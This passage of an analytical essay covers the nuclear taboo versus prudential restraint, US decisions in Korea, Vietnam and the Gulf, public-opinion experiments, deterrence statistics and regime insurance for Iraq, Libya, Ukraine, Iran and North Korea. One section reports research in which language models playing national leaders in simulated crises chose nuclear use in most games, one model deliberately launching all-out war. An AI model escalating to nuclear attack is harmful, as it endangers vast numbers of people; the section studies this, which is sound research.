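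| Prudential tradition | It would set a precedent and ruin the user's reputation | Leaders who call it wrong whatever the consequences |
| Taboo | It is wrong | Detailed plans and repeated threats to do it |

T. V. Paul, another political scientist, gave the prudential account. In *Nuclear Taboo and War Initiation*, Paul (1995) examined wars that non-nuclear states had started against nuclear ones, and he too wrote of a taboo. In his 2009 book *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons*, he preferred "tradition". He argued that leaders hold back largely because they fear for their country's reputation and do not want to encourage others to use the weapons. Over time this restraint became an informal norm, but a government might drop it if its interests changed.

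Paul's strongest evidence is that governments have kept planning for the nuclear use they supposedly find unthinkable. According to *Nuclear Shibboleths* (2024), advisers gave President Kennedy a plan during the Berlin crisis of 1961 for four phases of escalation, ending in general nuclear war. But plans alone don't settle the matter, because a government may prepare for something it hopes never to do, especially if the preparations deter an enemy.

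### Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf

In *The Nuclear Taboo*, Tannenwald (1999) tried to separate these explanations by studying wars in which the United States could have used nuclear weapons with little fear of nuclear retaliation. If only practical considerations mattered, the records should show officials discussing targets, stockpiles and the risk of a wider war. If a taboo mattered, the records should also show officials calling nuclear use wrong, or complaining that others did.

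In 1945 hardly anyone in the American government objected to using the atomic bomb, and the few who did had to make the case against it. By the Korean War, five years later, the burden of argument had shifted to those who wanted to use it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had practical objections. The United States had too few bombs to spare any from the defence of Europe, Korea offered few good targets, and an indecisive attack would make the bomb less frightening elsewhere. Officials also worried about world opinion. In November 1950 a State Department officer warned that people would react very differently to an atomic attack than to conventional bombing, even if the two achieved exactly the same result. Asian governments were already asking whether Americans would use such a weapon only on Asians.

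Some officials had moral objections of their own. Matthew Ridgway, who took command in Korea in 1951, later called nuclear use "the ultimate in immorality" unless it was for retaliation or the survival of the homeland. President Truman's advisers considered destroying a large dam on the Yalu River. The air force chief of staff flew over it and dropped the biggest conventional bomb the Americans had, which barely marked it. He reported that only a nuclear weapon could destroy the dam, and Truman refused to use one.

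The practical and moral reasons for not using nuclear weapons in Korea are hard to separate. Officers' judgements about whether Korea had suitable targets tended to match their views on whether to use the weapons. In March 1951 a research group told the American command that there were many large targets, but that the army was not trained or equipped to hit them in time. Tannenwald suggests that Truman's dislike of the bomb had slowed those preparations. If so, the bomb's apparent military unsuitability came partly from an earlier moral judgement.

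President Eisenhower, who took office in January 1953, disliked the taboo. His National Security Council discussed using nuclear weapons in Korea seven times that spring. By then the United States had over a thousand warheads, compared with 250 in 1949, so scarcity no longer mattered. Eisenhower said the "tabu" on atomic weapons would have to be destroyed. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, complained that the country was spending vast sums on weapons it could not use because of world opinion. Both men were speaking in private meetings, so they were not trying to impress an enemy.

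In May 1953 the council nevertheless approved a plan for a major attack on China if the peace talks failed. American forces would use mustard gas to drive Chinese soldiers out of their trenches and then hit them with atomic weapons. China accepted the armistice terms a few weeks later, for reasons that probably had little to do with nuclear threats. Korea is therefore strong evidence that American leaders thought there was a taboo, but much weaker evidence that it would have stopped them. Tannenwald claims only that the taboo prevented a casual decision to use the weapons and so gained time.

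In Vietnam the United States accepted defeat by a non-nuclear enemy rather than use nuclear weapons. Presidents Kennedy and Johnson barely considered them, and Nixon only studied options and made vague threats. McGeorge Bundy, who had advised Kennedy and Johnson, later said that small nuclear weapons could have destroyed ports, bridges, railways and airfields, quite possibly with fewer deaths than the war caused. He also said that fear of Soviet or Chinese nuclear retaliation had played very little part in that restraint.

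The military case was less clear than Bundy suggested. In 1967 a group of physicists advising the Pentagon concluded that tactical nuclear weapons would bring no decisive advantage in Vietnam, and that American forces would be very vulnerable if the other side obtained some. Officials also feared that a nuclear attack would bring China into the war, though the Joint Chiefs thought this risk was fairly low and civilian leaders thought it was high. Tannenwald argues that political and moral worries counted for more because nobody could settle the question. That is plausible, but fear of a war with China would have been enough to restrain a president even without a taboo.

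According to Tannenwald, American leaders took the taboo for granted by the Gulf War of 1991, and people said that only a barbarian would use nuclear weapons. She adds that this attitude may have made other kinds of destruction easier to accept, since a conventional bombing campaign looked moderate by comparison. There was also a practical objection. Colin Powell, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, recalled in his memoirs that he had ordered a study of nuclear options, which found that seriously damaging a single armoured division in the desert would take a considerable number of tactical weapons.

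The Gulf War also showed that a government can maintain a nuclear threat after deciding not to carry it out. President George H. W. Bush had privately ruled out nuclear retaliation even if Iraq used chemical weapons, but his secretary of state, James Baker, deliberately left the Iraqis with the impression that it was possible. Iraq did not use its chemical weapons, though nobody can be sure that the threat was the reason.

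The taboo appears real across the three wars, but it was seldom the only obstacle to nuclear use. Paul's tradition and Tannenwald's taboo are hard to tell apart in practice, because a leader who fears for the country's reputation is reacting to other people's belief that nuclear use is wrong. The difference would matter most after someone had used a nuclear weapon and gained from it. A tradition based on prudence might then collapse, while a moral taboo could survive, or even grow stronger because people were revolted by the attack.

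### How condemnation weakens a threat

A leader who thinks nuclear use is wrong is unlikely to order it for a modest gain. Even a leader without such scruples would face a backlash if other people condemned the attack, so the target has reason to doubt the threat either way. In the earlier example of the border province, the attacker would lose 300 from the backlash, but might lose only 30 if the world barely objected to nuclear attacks. A government might accept a loss of 30, but probably not 300, to keep up a reputation for carrying out its threats.

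The taboo should weaken the credibility of nuclear threats most when the target has no nuclear weapons. A threat against a nuclear-armed target is already doubtful because the target can retaliate. When the target can't retaliate, condemnation may be the strongest remaining reason not to carry out the threat. The taboo therefore makes nuclear weapons less useful in the situations where their owner's military advantage is greatest.

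*Roundtable XI-15* (Trager, Beardsley and colleagues, 2020) discussed Sechser and Fuhrmann's book on nuclear coercion, which relies heavily on this backlash. Tannenwald called it "a book of closet constructivism", meaning that its argument depends on norms without being presented that way. On her reading, nuclear threats lack credibility because people regard nuclear use as illegitimate. Sechser and Fuhrmann answered that legitimacy need not be the only reason, since governments might punish a nuclear attacker purely out of self-interest, to discourage future blackmail.

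If they are right, nuclear use would provoke some backlash even if nobody thought it immoral. But punishing an attacker is expensive, and each government would rather leave it to others. A shared belief that nuclear use is unacceptable makes it easier for governments to act together, so the norm probably increases the backlash even when they act out of self-interest.

Dan Reiter, another contributor, doubted that the backlash would always be large. In late 2002 and early 2003, millions of Europeans marched against invading Iraq, and the United States invaded anyway. Reiter suggested that condemnation would be milder if a state used a nuclear threat to reverse an invasion of an important ally. He compared nuclear coercion to a fire axe behind glass, which is useful in rare and desperate circumstances. Sechser and Fuhrmann accepted that such circumstances could arise. They thought a nuclear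 threat would be most believable from a country that had a weak army and whose survival was in danger, such as Pakistan if Indian troops were marching on Islamabad.

That example is a deterrent threat, and it shows why the taboo weakens threats that back demands more than threats made in self-defence. The International Court left open whether threatening or using nuclear weapons would be lawful in such a case, whereas few people would excuse a state that destroyed a city because its neighbour had refused to hand over a province.

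The taboo can still weaken deterrence in smaller conflicts. Besides Argentina in 1982, Paul's list of non-nuclear states that attacked nuclear-armed ones includes China in Korea, Egypt and Syria in 1973, and Iraq when it fired missiles at Israel in 1991. Tannenwald argues that such governments may have counted on the norm to protect them. Sechser and Fuhrmann acknowledge that their theory might extend to these cases but leave the question to later research. Most of the attackers had limited aims, which suggests they expected nuclear weapons to protect a state's existence but not everything it held.

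### What people say in surveys

A president who expected voters to be horrified by the use of nuclear weapons would have another reason not to use them. Survey experiments test whether voters would react that way. Researchers give randomly chosen groups different versions of a story, so apart from chance, any difference in their answers must come from the difference between the stories.

Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published the best-known early experiment in 2013 as *Atomic Aversion*. Americans read a scenario in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon at a site in Syria, and the United States could destroy the site with either conventional or nuclear missiles. The expected civilian deaths were the same for both options. When both kinds of missile had a 90 per cent chance of success, about 19 per cent of respondents preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional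 missiles had a 45 per cent chance, about 51 per cent did.

Most people avoided nuclear weapons when other weapons would work as well, but many changed their minds when nuclear weapons worked better. That is how people treat a preference, and a strict taboo should be less affected by the disadvantages of keeping it. The disadvantage in the story was very large, however, because a failed strike might leave terrorists with an atomic bomb.

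Sagan and Valentino went further in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), which recreated the choice of 1945. In its scenario, Iran attacks an American aircraft carrier and kills 2,403 people, the American death toll at Pearl Harbor. The United States invades, and the invasion stalls. The president can continue the invasion, which would kill about 20,000 more American soldiers, or bomb Mashhad, Iran's second-largest city, to shock the government into surrender.

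| Attack on Mashhad | Share preferring it to the ground war |
|---|---|
| Conventional bombing, 100,000 civilians killed | about 67% |
| Nuclear strike, 100,000 civilians killed | about 56% |
| Nuclear strike, 2 million civilians killed | about 48% |

About 60 per cent said they would approve of the nuclear strike if the president ordered it, even with 2 million dead. The experiment bears directly on compellence because the bomb is meant to make a non-nuclear government give in. The difference between the first two rows, about 11 percentage points, roughly measures how much people minded that the weapon was nuclear. Their willingness to kill civilians by either means is much more striking.

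Later studies qualified these findings without overturning them. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery reran the Iran experiment for *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020) and found less support for the bombing when people first had to think about the laws of war. Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino found in *Kettles of Hawks* (2022) that many people in Britain, France and Israel were also willing to use nuclear weapons when they worked better than conventional ones. Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco surveyed Russians about a hypothetical war with NATO for *From Moscow with a Mushroom Cloud?* (2023) and found strong opposition to nuclear use. The answers depend on the scenario, the wording and the country.

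Surveys are also an uncertain guide to what leaders would do. A respondent has no generals to question, no allies to consult and no responsibility for the dead. Respondents in the Iran study also had to accept that one bomb would probably end the war, which no adviser could promise. Elites may also think differently from the public. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), Reid Pauly found that the officials and experts who played American war games during the Cold War were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons. In Schwartz and Horowitz's surveys on automated threats, British MPs and the public differed.

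American records also show that officials often worried about foreign opinion. Truman's government studied attitudes in Europe and Asia, and its allies objected strongly. A poll of Americans cannot measure this foreign opposition. But the experiments do count against the idea that public horror would stop a determined president. After 1945 about 80 per cent of Americans approved of the atomic bombings, so voters may well accept a nuclear attack once their government has carried it out and says it saved lives.

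### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In 2026 researchers began putting similar questions to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. For *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three of them play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all since replaced by newer versions. On each turn both sides announced an intention, then secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to nuclear attacks on cities.

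Tactical nuclear use occurred in 95 per cent of the games and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76 per cent. The only game without nuclear use was one GPT-5.2 played against itself. Payne counts every option from a limited strike upwards as tactical use, including two that are really threats, so the share of games with a nuclear explosion may be somewhat lower. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose something less extreme, and a rule that simulates accidents escalated it.

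Threats did not work well. The models issued 285 conditional threats. The opponent took a milder action on the next turn after 77 of them (27 per cent) and carried on or escalated after the other 208. Even the milder actions were not compliance in the ordinary sense, because no model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Payne does not report how often opponents eased off when nobody had threatened them, so it is impossible to tell whether the threats had any effect. Many of the threats were meant to deter rather than compel, such as warnings against a nuclear launch.

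Payne concludes that the taboo did little to restrain the models. The rules of the game are a large part of the reason. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a side with enough territory won. Threats against cities counted in full only after one side had used a nuclear weapon, so players had a reason to use one. Nuclear combat destroyed forces on both sides, but the rules included no sanctions, lost allies or angry voters. Some of the instructions also encouraged escalation. One was a warning that hesitation meant annihilation. Another mentioned the nuclear taboo but required players to consider all options when the nation's existence was at stake.

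GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. The games with deadlines also had different stories, so time pressure may not fully explain the difference.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, obtained very different results in August. They gave eight models single multiple-choice questions instead of a long game. Experts wrote 76 crisis scenarios, and the models had to recommend no escalation, a conventional threat or attack, or a nuclear threat or attack. Each model recommended a nuclear attack in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended nuclear threats much more often, in 8 to 22 per cent of their answers.

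GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so a difference between models cannot explain the whole contrast. Some of it is arithmetic. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, which gave the two players 32 chances to use a nuclear weapon. If each of those choices carried an independent 2 per cent risk, the chance of at least one use would be:

1 − 0.98³² ≈ 48 per cent

A tendency that looks negligible in a single answer can thus lead to nuclear use in almost half of all games. The rest of the gap probably comes from the rewards, the deadlines and how each side responded to the other's escalation.

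Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43 per cent of cases. The models chose a nuclear threat or attack in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea but in only 10 per cent when advising the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to the nation's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate for three models by between 4 and 8 percentage points.

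Jensen and colleagues point out that the benchmark's 2 per cent rate of nuclear use is consistent with a taboo, but it is equally consistent with prudence, or with training that discourages violent answers. Nobody has yet put the same scenarios to human experts, so it isn't clear whether that rate is high or low.

Neither study can measure the strength of the taboo among people. Models learn from human writing, which includes decades of strategists discussing limited nuclear war as well as accounts of Hiroshima. Their choices may depend on which of these a prompt resembles. Payne suggests that the models lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev. He also says the human taboo may be weaker than it looks, because no one has yet tested it under enough pressure. His games are not enough to tell which explanation is right, since the models differ from human leaders in many ways besides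 lacking fear.

Simulations are better suited to testing how the taboo works. A norm restrains people partly because they expect others to punish those who break it, and Payne's rules left that punishment out. Researchers could rerun the games with allies who desert a state after it uses a nuclear weapon, and have humans play under both sets of rules. If the new rules sharply reduced nuclear use among the humans but not the models, the models would be a poor guide to human restraint. If nuclear use fell among both, much of the restraint that people attribute to conscience would come from the expectation of a backlash.

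## Protection for nuclear states and insurance for weak regimes

No foreign army has conquered a state that had nuclear weapons, and no one has used nuclear weapons against one. That is most of what people mean when they say nuclear deterrence works. But the protection is incomplete. Enemies have invaded land held by nuclear-armed states, fired missiles at their cities and blown up their bombers.

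### Attacks on nuclear-armed states

Israel probably had a few nuclear weapons by October 1973, when Egypt and Syria attacked the Sinai peninsula and the Golan Heights, which Israel had captured from them in 1967. The Egyptians crossed the Suez Canal and dug in a few kilometres beyond it. Fear of nuclear weapons may have helped to keep the plan so limited, but Egypt also needed to stay within range of its anti-aircraft missiles. When its tanks advanced further on 14 October, the Israelis destroyed more than 200 of them.

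The Falkland Islands were a much smaller stake for Britain in 1982. About 1,800 people lived there, nearly 13,000 kilometres from London, and nobody thought Britain's existence depended on the islands. India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons the year before they fought at Kargil in 1999. India's government told its air force not to cross the line that divides Kashmir, even though this made the Pakistani posts harder to bomb. The two arsenals seem to have kept the war small without preventing it.

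Ukraine's incursion into the Kursk region is more surprising, because Kursk is undisputed Russian territory. Ukrainian troops crossed the border on 6 August 2024 and soon claimed about 1,300 square kilometres. Russia, helped by North Korean soldiers, took until the following spring to drive most of them out. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine launched 117 drones from lorries near Russian air bases, one of them in Siberia, and hit bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials thought the number was about half that. Russia's published doctrine lists attacks that could disrupt its nuclear response as possible grounds for nuclear use, but Russia answered with conventional missiles and drones. It still had its submarines and land-based missiles, so the raid did not affect its ability to destroy Ukraine.

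Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel in April and October 2024, and again during the wars of June 2025 and 2026. In 2026 it also attacked American bases. Israel had struck first in both wars, and a country already under attack is much harder to deter. A deterrent threat offers safety in return for restraint, but Iran was being bombed whether or not it held back.

Most of these attackers could not have conquered their opponent even if it had lacked nuclear weapons. Argentina could never have occupied Britain, and Ukraine cannot march on Moscow, so their restraint is weak evidence for nuclear deterrence. Strong enemies that had a reason to intervene but stayed out are better evidence. NATO has stayed out of the fighting in Ukraine, and India stopped at Pakistan's border in 2001–02.

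### The statistics of war between nuclear states

Political scientists have also looked for evidence of deterrence in data on pairs of states. Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, found that the odds of war drop steeply when both states have nuclear weapons, but that disputes and wars are more likely when only one does. Rauchhaus took these findings as support for the stability–instability paradox, the idea that states that dare not fight an all-out war with each other may feel freer to start smaller conflicts.

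Using methods they considered more appropriate, Bell and Miller found in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015) that two nuclear states are not significantly less likely to fight a war than other pairs of states. They noted that earlier work implied two nuclear states were about 2.7 million times less likely to do so.

No weapon could plausibly make that much difference. Estimates of this size usually arise when one group in the data has no wars, or almost none, because the estimated risk for that group can then fall close to zero. If ordinary rivals went to war once in every 2,000 years of rivalry, and nuclear rivals had 500 such years between them, the nuclear rivals would have a 78 per cent chance of fighting no wars even if their weapons made no difference. A single war in those 500 years would make their war rate four times that of ordinary rivals.

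That single war is Kargil, which may not qualify as a war. Researchers usually require 1,000 battle deaths, and the two governments' own figures add up to slightly fewer, though other estimates are higher. Because a finding like this can depend on the death count in one conflict, it does not settle whether nuclear weapons prevent wars, and Bell and Miller's result does not show that the weapons have no effect.

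Bell and Miller also disagreed with Rauchhaus about pairs in which only one state has nuclear weapons. They found more low-level conflict in these pairs but not more war. They attributed this to states taking on wider interests after getting the bomb, rather than relying on its protection to attack stronger neighbours. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* later questioned this result too. Bell and Miller had included every pair of states in the world, most of which have nothing to fight about, and had pooled them as if they were comparable. The paper tried other ways of handling those differences and found a robust deterrent effect but no robust emboldening effect.

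Evidence from crises also suggests that deterrence works, within limits. *Nuclear weapons as shields* (Beardsley and Asal, 2009) examined international crises from 1945 to 2000 and concluded that the opponents of nuclear states hold back from violent aggression, but that the weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred.

Nuclear states may have replaced some direct violence with indirect conflict, such as arming each other's enemies. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, argue that earlier studies reached mixed results because they overlooked indirect conflict. They found significantly more of it between pairs of nuclear states. For example, the Soviet Union armed North Vietnam during its war with the United States, which later armed the Afghan rebels fighting Soviet troops.

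Secure nuclear arsenals may even encourage conventional war. In the model in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024), conventional war becomes far less likely when one side has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons, because any fight could then turn nuclear. When two states are both sure they could retaliate, they have less to fear from a border war. On this view, much of the protection comes from the danger that a war will turn nuclear, so safer arsenals would provide less protection.

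### The argument for regime insurance

A weak government with a powerful enemy may care less about averages than about its own survival. Regime insurance is the protection a nuclear arsenal gives a government against being overthrown from abroad. The argument for it has five premises:

1. A stronger state could overthrow the government by force, and might try.
2. The government's army, allies and treaties are not enough to prevent this.
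3. The stronger state believes that a government about to fall might use its nuclear weapons.
4. Some of the weapons would survive a surprise attack, and the damage they could do outweighs what the stronger state would gain.
5. The government can finish its weapons before anyone stops it.

Nuclear threats are most believable when the government making them is about to fall, and even a small arsenal can deter. An attacker that expects to leave just two or three warheads undestroyed has to consider that it could lose two or three cities. AI might make hidden launchers easier to find, and small arsenals would then deter less reliably.

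Finishing the weapons is the hard part. Let a be the chance that a foreign enemy will overthrow the government if it never seeks the bomb. Let b be the chance that this happens while it is building one, and c the chance once the weapons are ready. Trying to build the bomb makes the government safer if:

b + (1 − b) × c < a

Suppose a government's risk is 20 per cent without nuclear weapons and 2 per cent once it has them. Trying to build them is worthwhile only if the risk during the programme is below about 18 per cent. If that risk is 30 per cent, the government would be safer without a programme, even if the finished weapons protected it completely. Beardsley and Asal found that states with nuclear-weapons programmes get into more crises, though this may be partly because states in danger are more likely to start programmes.

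Nuclear weapons have not reliably protected governments from internal threats. The Soviet Union had more than 25,000 warheads when it broke up in 1991. Pakistan's army overthrew the country's elected government in October 1999, seventeen months after its nuclear tests.

### Pakistan, Iraq, Libya and Ukraine

Pakistan has fought India both with and without the bomb. In December 1971 India defeated it in thirteen days and helped East Pakistan, where more than half of all Pakistanis lived, become independent as Bangladesh. India has never attempted anything like that since Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. But in May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir, India fired missiles at targets in Pakistan's heartland, and the two countries fought for four days. The bomb seems to have protected Pakistan from defeat on the scale of 1971 but not from smaller attacks.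 However, India showed little wish to conquer the rest of Pakistan even in 1971, when it could have tried.

Iraq is the usual example of a government that fell because it had no bomb. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and international inspectors dismantled what was left of the nuclear programme after the Gulf War of 1991. In 2003 the United States invaded, partly on the grounds that Iraq was again seeking nuclear weapons. Saddam Hussein, Iraq's president, was under suspicion but had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A finished arsenal might have saved him, but he had already tried and failed to build one.

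Libya's Muammar Gaddafi gave up his nuclear programme in December 2003 in return for better relations with the West. Eight years later, rebels overthrew and killed him with the help of NATO aircraft. North Korean officials have cited his fate ever since. But Gaddafi had no weapon to give up. Many of his centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, were still in boxes, and his scientists may never have succeeded in building a bomb. A few warheads might well have kept NATO's aircraft away, but they would not have prevented the revolt, which began inside Libya.

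Ukraine had about 1,900 long-range Soviet warheads on its soil at independence and sent the last of them to Russia in 1996. In the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders, but none promised to fight for it. Russia took Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. Many Ukrainians understandably regret the bargain.

Keeping the warheads would have been difficult, however. Moscow controlled the launch codes, so Ukraine would have needed time, and money it did not have, to gain control of the weapons or rebuild them. Russia and the United States both opposed the idea, and Russia might have attacked before Ukraine succeeded. In terms of the formula, Ukraine avoided a high risk in the 1990s by accepting a later one that looked low at the time but turned out to be high. Its government has survived since 2022 without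 nuclear weapons, with a large army and foreign arms, although the country has suffered terrible losses.

### Iran at the threshold

Iran sought some of the protection of a bomb without building one. It enriched uranium to 60 per cent, a short step from the roughly 90 per cent used in weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium at or slightly below that level when Israel attacked on 13 June 2025. According to *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy, 2026), this was enough for ten weapons if enriched further. The IAEA had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme, but Israel and the United States argued that Iran was getting too close to a bomb. In twelve days they destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be running.

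A state with an unfinished nuclear weapons programme gives its enemies a reason to attack but has no warheads to deter them. *The North Korean Way of Proliferation* concluded that Iran's failure vindicated North Korea, which had largely avoided delays in turning its programme into weapons. That overstates how fast North Korea moved, since it froze its plutonium production for eight years, but it did eventually build the weapons.

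The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. An Israeli air strike killed the Iranian supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day, and his son Mojtaba succeeded him. The American government gave several reasons for the attack, including regime change and preventing an Iranian bomb. 19FortyFive's *Why America Is Bombing Iran But Never Bombed North Korea* judged preventing a bomb the most defensible. Iran blocked the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for the world's oil, and fuel prices rose everywhere.

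The Iranian government, which had no nuclear weapons, was still in power in December 2026 after two nuclear-armed states had tried to bring it down. Major fighting had ended in the summer, and the United States was relying on sanctions. CBS News' *U.N. agency pushes for access to key Iran nuclear site* quoted President Trump as saying in November, "We don't need a deal with Iran." The government's survival counts against the premise that only the bomb can protect such a regime, but Iran's leaders would surely have preferred an arsenal that prevented the attack.

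Nobody outside Iran knows what has happened to the uranium. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency did not know the exact location of another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, or whether it held nuclear material. The agency had planned to inspect the plant on the day the bombing began. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany complained that the IAEA had lost track of the stockpile for a year and a half. Iran has ruled out sending its enriched uranium abroad.

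Some influential Iranians now want a bomb. Khamenei had forbidden nuclear weapons in a religious ruling, and Sharifi writes in *Influential Iranian Officials Openly Call For A Nuclear Bomb* that Khamenei's death weakened the political taboo around them. *Iran’s NPT exit debate* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, described growing calls to reconsider membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which Iran promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. Some of these calls came from the Assembly of Experts, the clerics who choose the supreme leader. Such talk may partly be meant to win Iran better terms in a settlement.

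The two wars have given Iran's government more reason to think that it is in danger without the bomb. It also knows that its enemies are willing to attack while it builds one, and that they can find and kill its leaders. Whether it now tries to build a bomb may depend mainly on how well it thinks it can hide the work.

### Why nobody bombed North Korea

North Korea got through the dangerous period of building a bomb without being attacked. In June 1994 the United States had a plan to strike its nuclear site at Yongbyon. South Korea's president, Kim Young-sam, summoned the American ambassador and pleaded with him to stop it. He told President Clinton that a war would kill countless people and ruin the South Korean economy. Fourteen years later, he told an American diplomat that he regretted opposing the strike. Park and Kidron (2026), in *Why North Korea Got the Bomb (And Iran Did Not, for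 Now)*, argue that North Korea succeeded because South Korea was unwilling to risk war, while Israel accepted that risk when it attacked nuclear sites in Iraq, Syria and Iran.

Much of this account comes from Kim's memoir, and others also worked to prevent a war. Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang that month and came back with the outline of a deal. But fear for Seoul was clearly a major reason for caution. The city lies about 50 kilometres from the border, and North Korean artillery could hit it or its suburbs within minutes. China had also promised in a 1961 treaty to defend North Korea.

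These defences make North Korea weaker evidence for nuclear insurance. Nobody invaded the country between the end of the Korean War in 1953 and its first nuclear test in 2006, so the bomb alone cannot explain the peace since then. The artillery helps explain how North Korea managed to build a bomb when Iraq could not, because it kept down the risk of an attack (b in the formula) while North Korea was building one.

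The bomb may still have added to North Korea's security, because its older protection was becoming less reliable. The Soviet Union recognised South Korea in 1990 and dissolved a year later, and China recognised South Korea in 1992. A future South Korean president might also have judged the risk of war differently, as Kim Young-sam eventually did. A long-range nuclear missile can also threaten the United States, which artillery near the border cannot reach.

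Kim Jong Un, North Korea's leader, has used the Iran war to justify keeping his nuclear weapons. In March 2026 he told his parliament that "the present situation clearly proves" he was right, according to Ripley's *Kim Jong Un uses Iran war to justify North Korea’s decision*. Experts consulted for DW's *North Korea watches and learns as US attacks Iran* (2026) also thought the war would teach North Korea that nuclear deterrence works. The war showed that enriched uranium is a poor substitute for a nuclear deterrent, but it did not test nuclear deterrence itself, because Iran had no nuclear weapons.

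The evidence that nuclear weapons protect states and regimes comes from very few cases. Among the states that an enemy might seriously have wanted to conquer, Pakistan has had tested nuclear weapons for 28 years and North Korea for 20. Even if each had faced a 2 per cent annual risk of conquest and the weapons had done nothing to reduce it, there would still have been a 38 per cent chance that both would survive to 2026. The theory behind regime insurance is strong, and no case contradicts it outright, but the record alone can't show whether the weapons protect regimes very well or not at all.

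### Threatening use, selling restraint and drawing in a patron

A small nuclear state may want more than survival. It can threaten to use its weapons, accept limits on its programme in return for concessions, or draw in a patron, a stronger state that helps because it fears what would happen otherwise. North Korea has tried all three.

| Kind of leverage | What North Korea gained | What it failed to gain |
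|---|---|---|
| Threatening use | Probably some extra protection from attack | Territory; the departure of American troops |
| Selling restraint | Fuel oil in the 1990s; a pause in large military exercises after 2018 | The power reactors it was promised; lasting relief from sanctions; normal relations with the United States |
| Drawing in a patron | Perhaps some of the food, fuel and diplomatic cover that China provides | Chinese approval of its bomb; protection from UN sanctions between 2006 and 2017 |

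North Korea threatens to use its nuclear weapons mostly to deter attack. When it wants something more, these threats are hard to believe, like other nuclear threats made to win concessions. A government that threatens to keep making plutonium unless somebody pays it to stop is easy to believe, because it loses little by continuing, may want the plutonium anyway, and can carry out the threat without destroying itself or anything else.

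The Agreed Framework of October 1994 worked on this basis. North Korea froze its reactor and its plutonium plant at Yongbyon and let inspectors watch them. In return, the United States arranged 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year, and an international consortium was to build two power reactors. The deal broke down in 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of a secret programme to enrich uranium, and the consortium never finished the reactors. Both sides still benefited fairly from the deal, since North Korea received several years of oil and the United States got eight years without new North Korean plutonium.

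A regime can win concessions by restraining its nuclear program and then resume it. North Korea restarted its nuclear site at Yongbyon, tested a bomb in 2006 and then negotiated over the same site again. Robert Gates, the American defence secretary, said in 2009 that he was tired of buying the same horse twice.

Trump met Kim Jong Un three times in 2018 and 2019. Cole (2026), in *Why the fourth Trump and Kim Jong Un summit keeps not happening*, recalls that their first meeting, in Singapore, produced a joint statement on security guarantees and a North Korean commitment towards denuclearisation. Trump also suspended large military exercises with South Korea. In Hanoi in February 2019, Kim offered to close Yongbyon if the United States agreed to lift the main UN sanctions. Trump wanted more than Yongbyon, and they parted without a deal.

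In 1994 North Korea could agree to a freeze and lose only some future plutonium, but in 2019 the United States wanted the finished weapons. Oil could not make up for losing them if the government saw them as its insurance against being overthrown. American promises could not easily replace the weapons either, since a later president could break those promises.

The gap has since widened. DW reported that in a March 2026 speech Kim again refused to trade disarmament for security guarantees. In June he told a party meeting to keep expanding the nuclear forces, and The News International's *Kim Jong Un defends North Korea's nuclear status* (2026) described his aim as arms-reduction talks rather than denuclearisation. The United States says it will make no concessions without full denuclearisation. The Jerusalem Post's *Will Donald Trump be able to get North Korea back* reported that Pyongyang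 had not replied to Washington before the November 2026 summit in China, where the two leaders might have met.

A more limited deal might still be possible. Experts interviewed for *Trump floats Kim summit in China* (Park, 2026) worried about an agreement that would ease sanctions while North Korea kept its short-range missiles. Such an agreement would make the United States safer but leave South Korea exposed.

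States without a bomb can also trade nuclear restraint for concessions. Iran accepted strict limits on enrichment in 2015 in return for relief from sanctions, but the United States left that agreement in 2018 and restored the sanctions. In June 2026 the two governments tried again. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reported that Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, while the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. Fighting resumed three weeks later. Iran was also offering to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, so it is hard to tell how much the uranium mattered in this bargain. The state offering concessions can also break the agreement, and when the United States did so, Iran, unlike North Korea, had no finished weapons to fall back on.

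Nuclear leverage is hardest to detect when a state uses it to draw in a patron, because patrons usually have other motives for helping. The evidence is thin for some writers' belief that Israel readied nuclear missiles in October 1973 partly to hurry American arms deliveries, and the United States had good reasons to help Israel anyway. The evidence is clearer for Pakistan, which wants outside mediation in its crises with India, while India resists it. American officials have rushed to mediate in those crises since 1998 because they feared a nuclear war.

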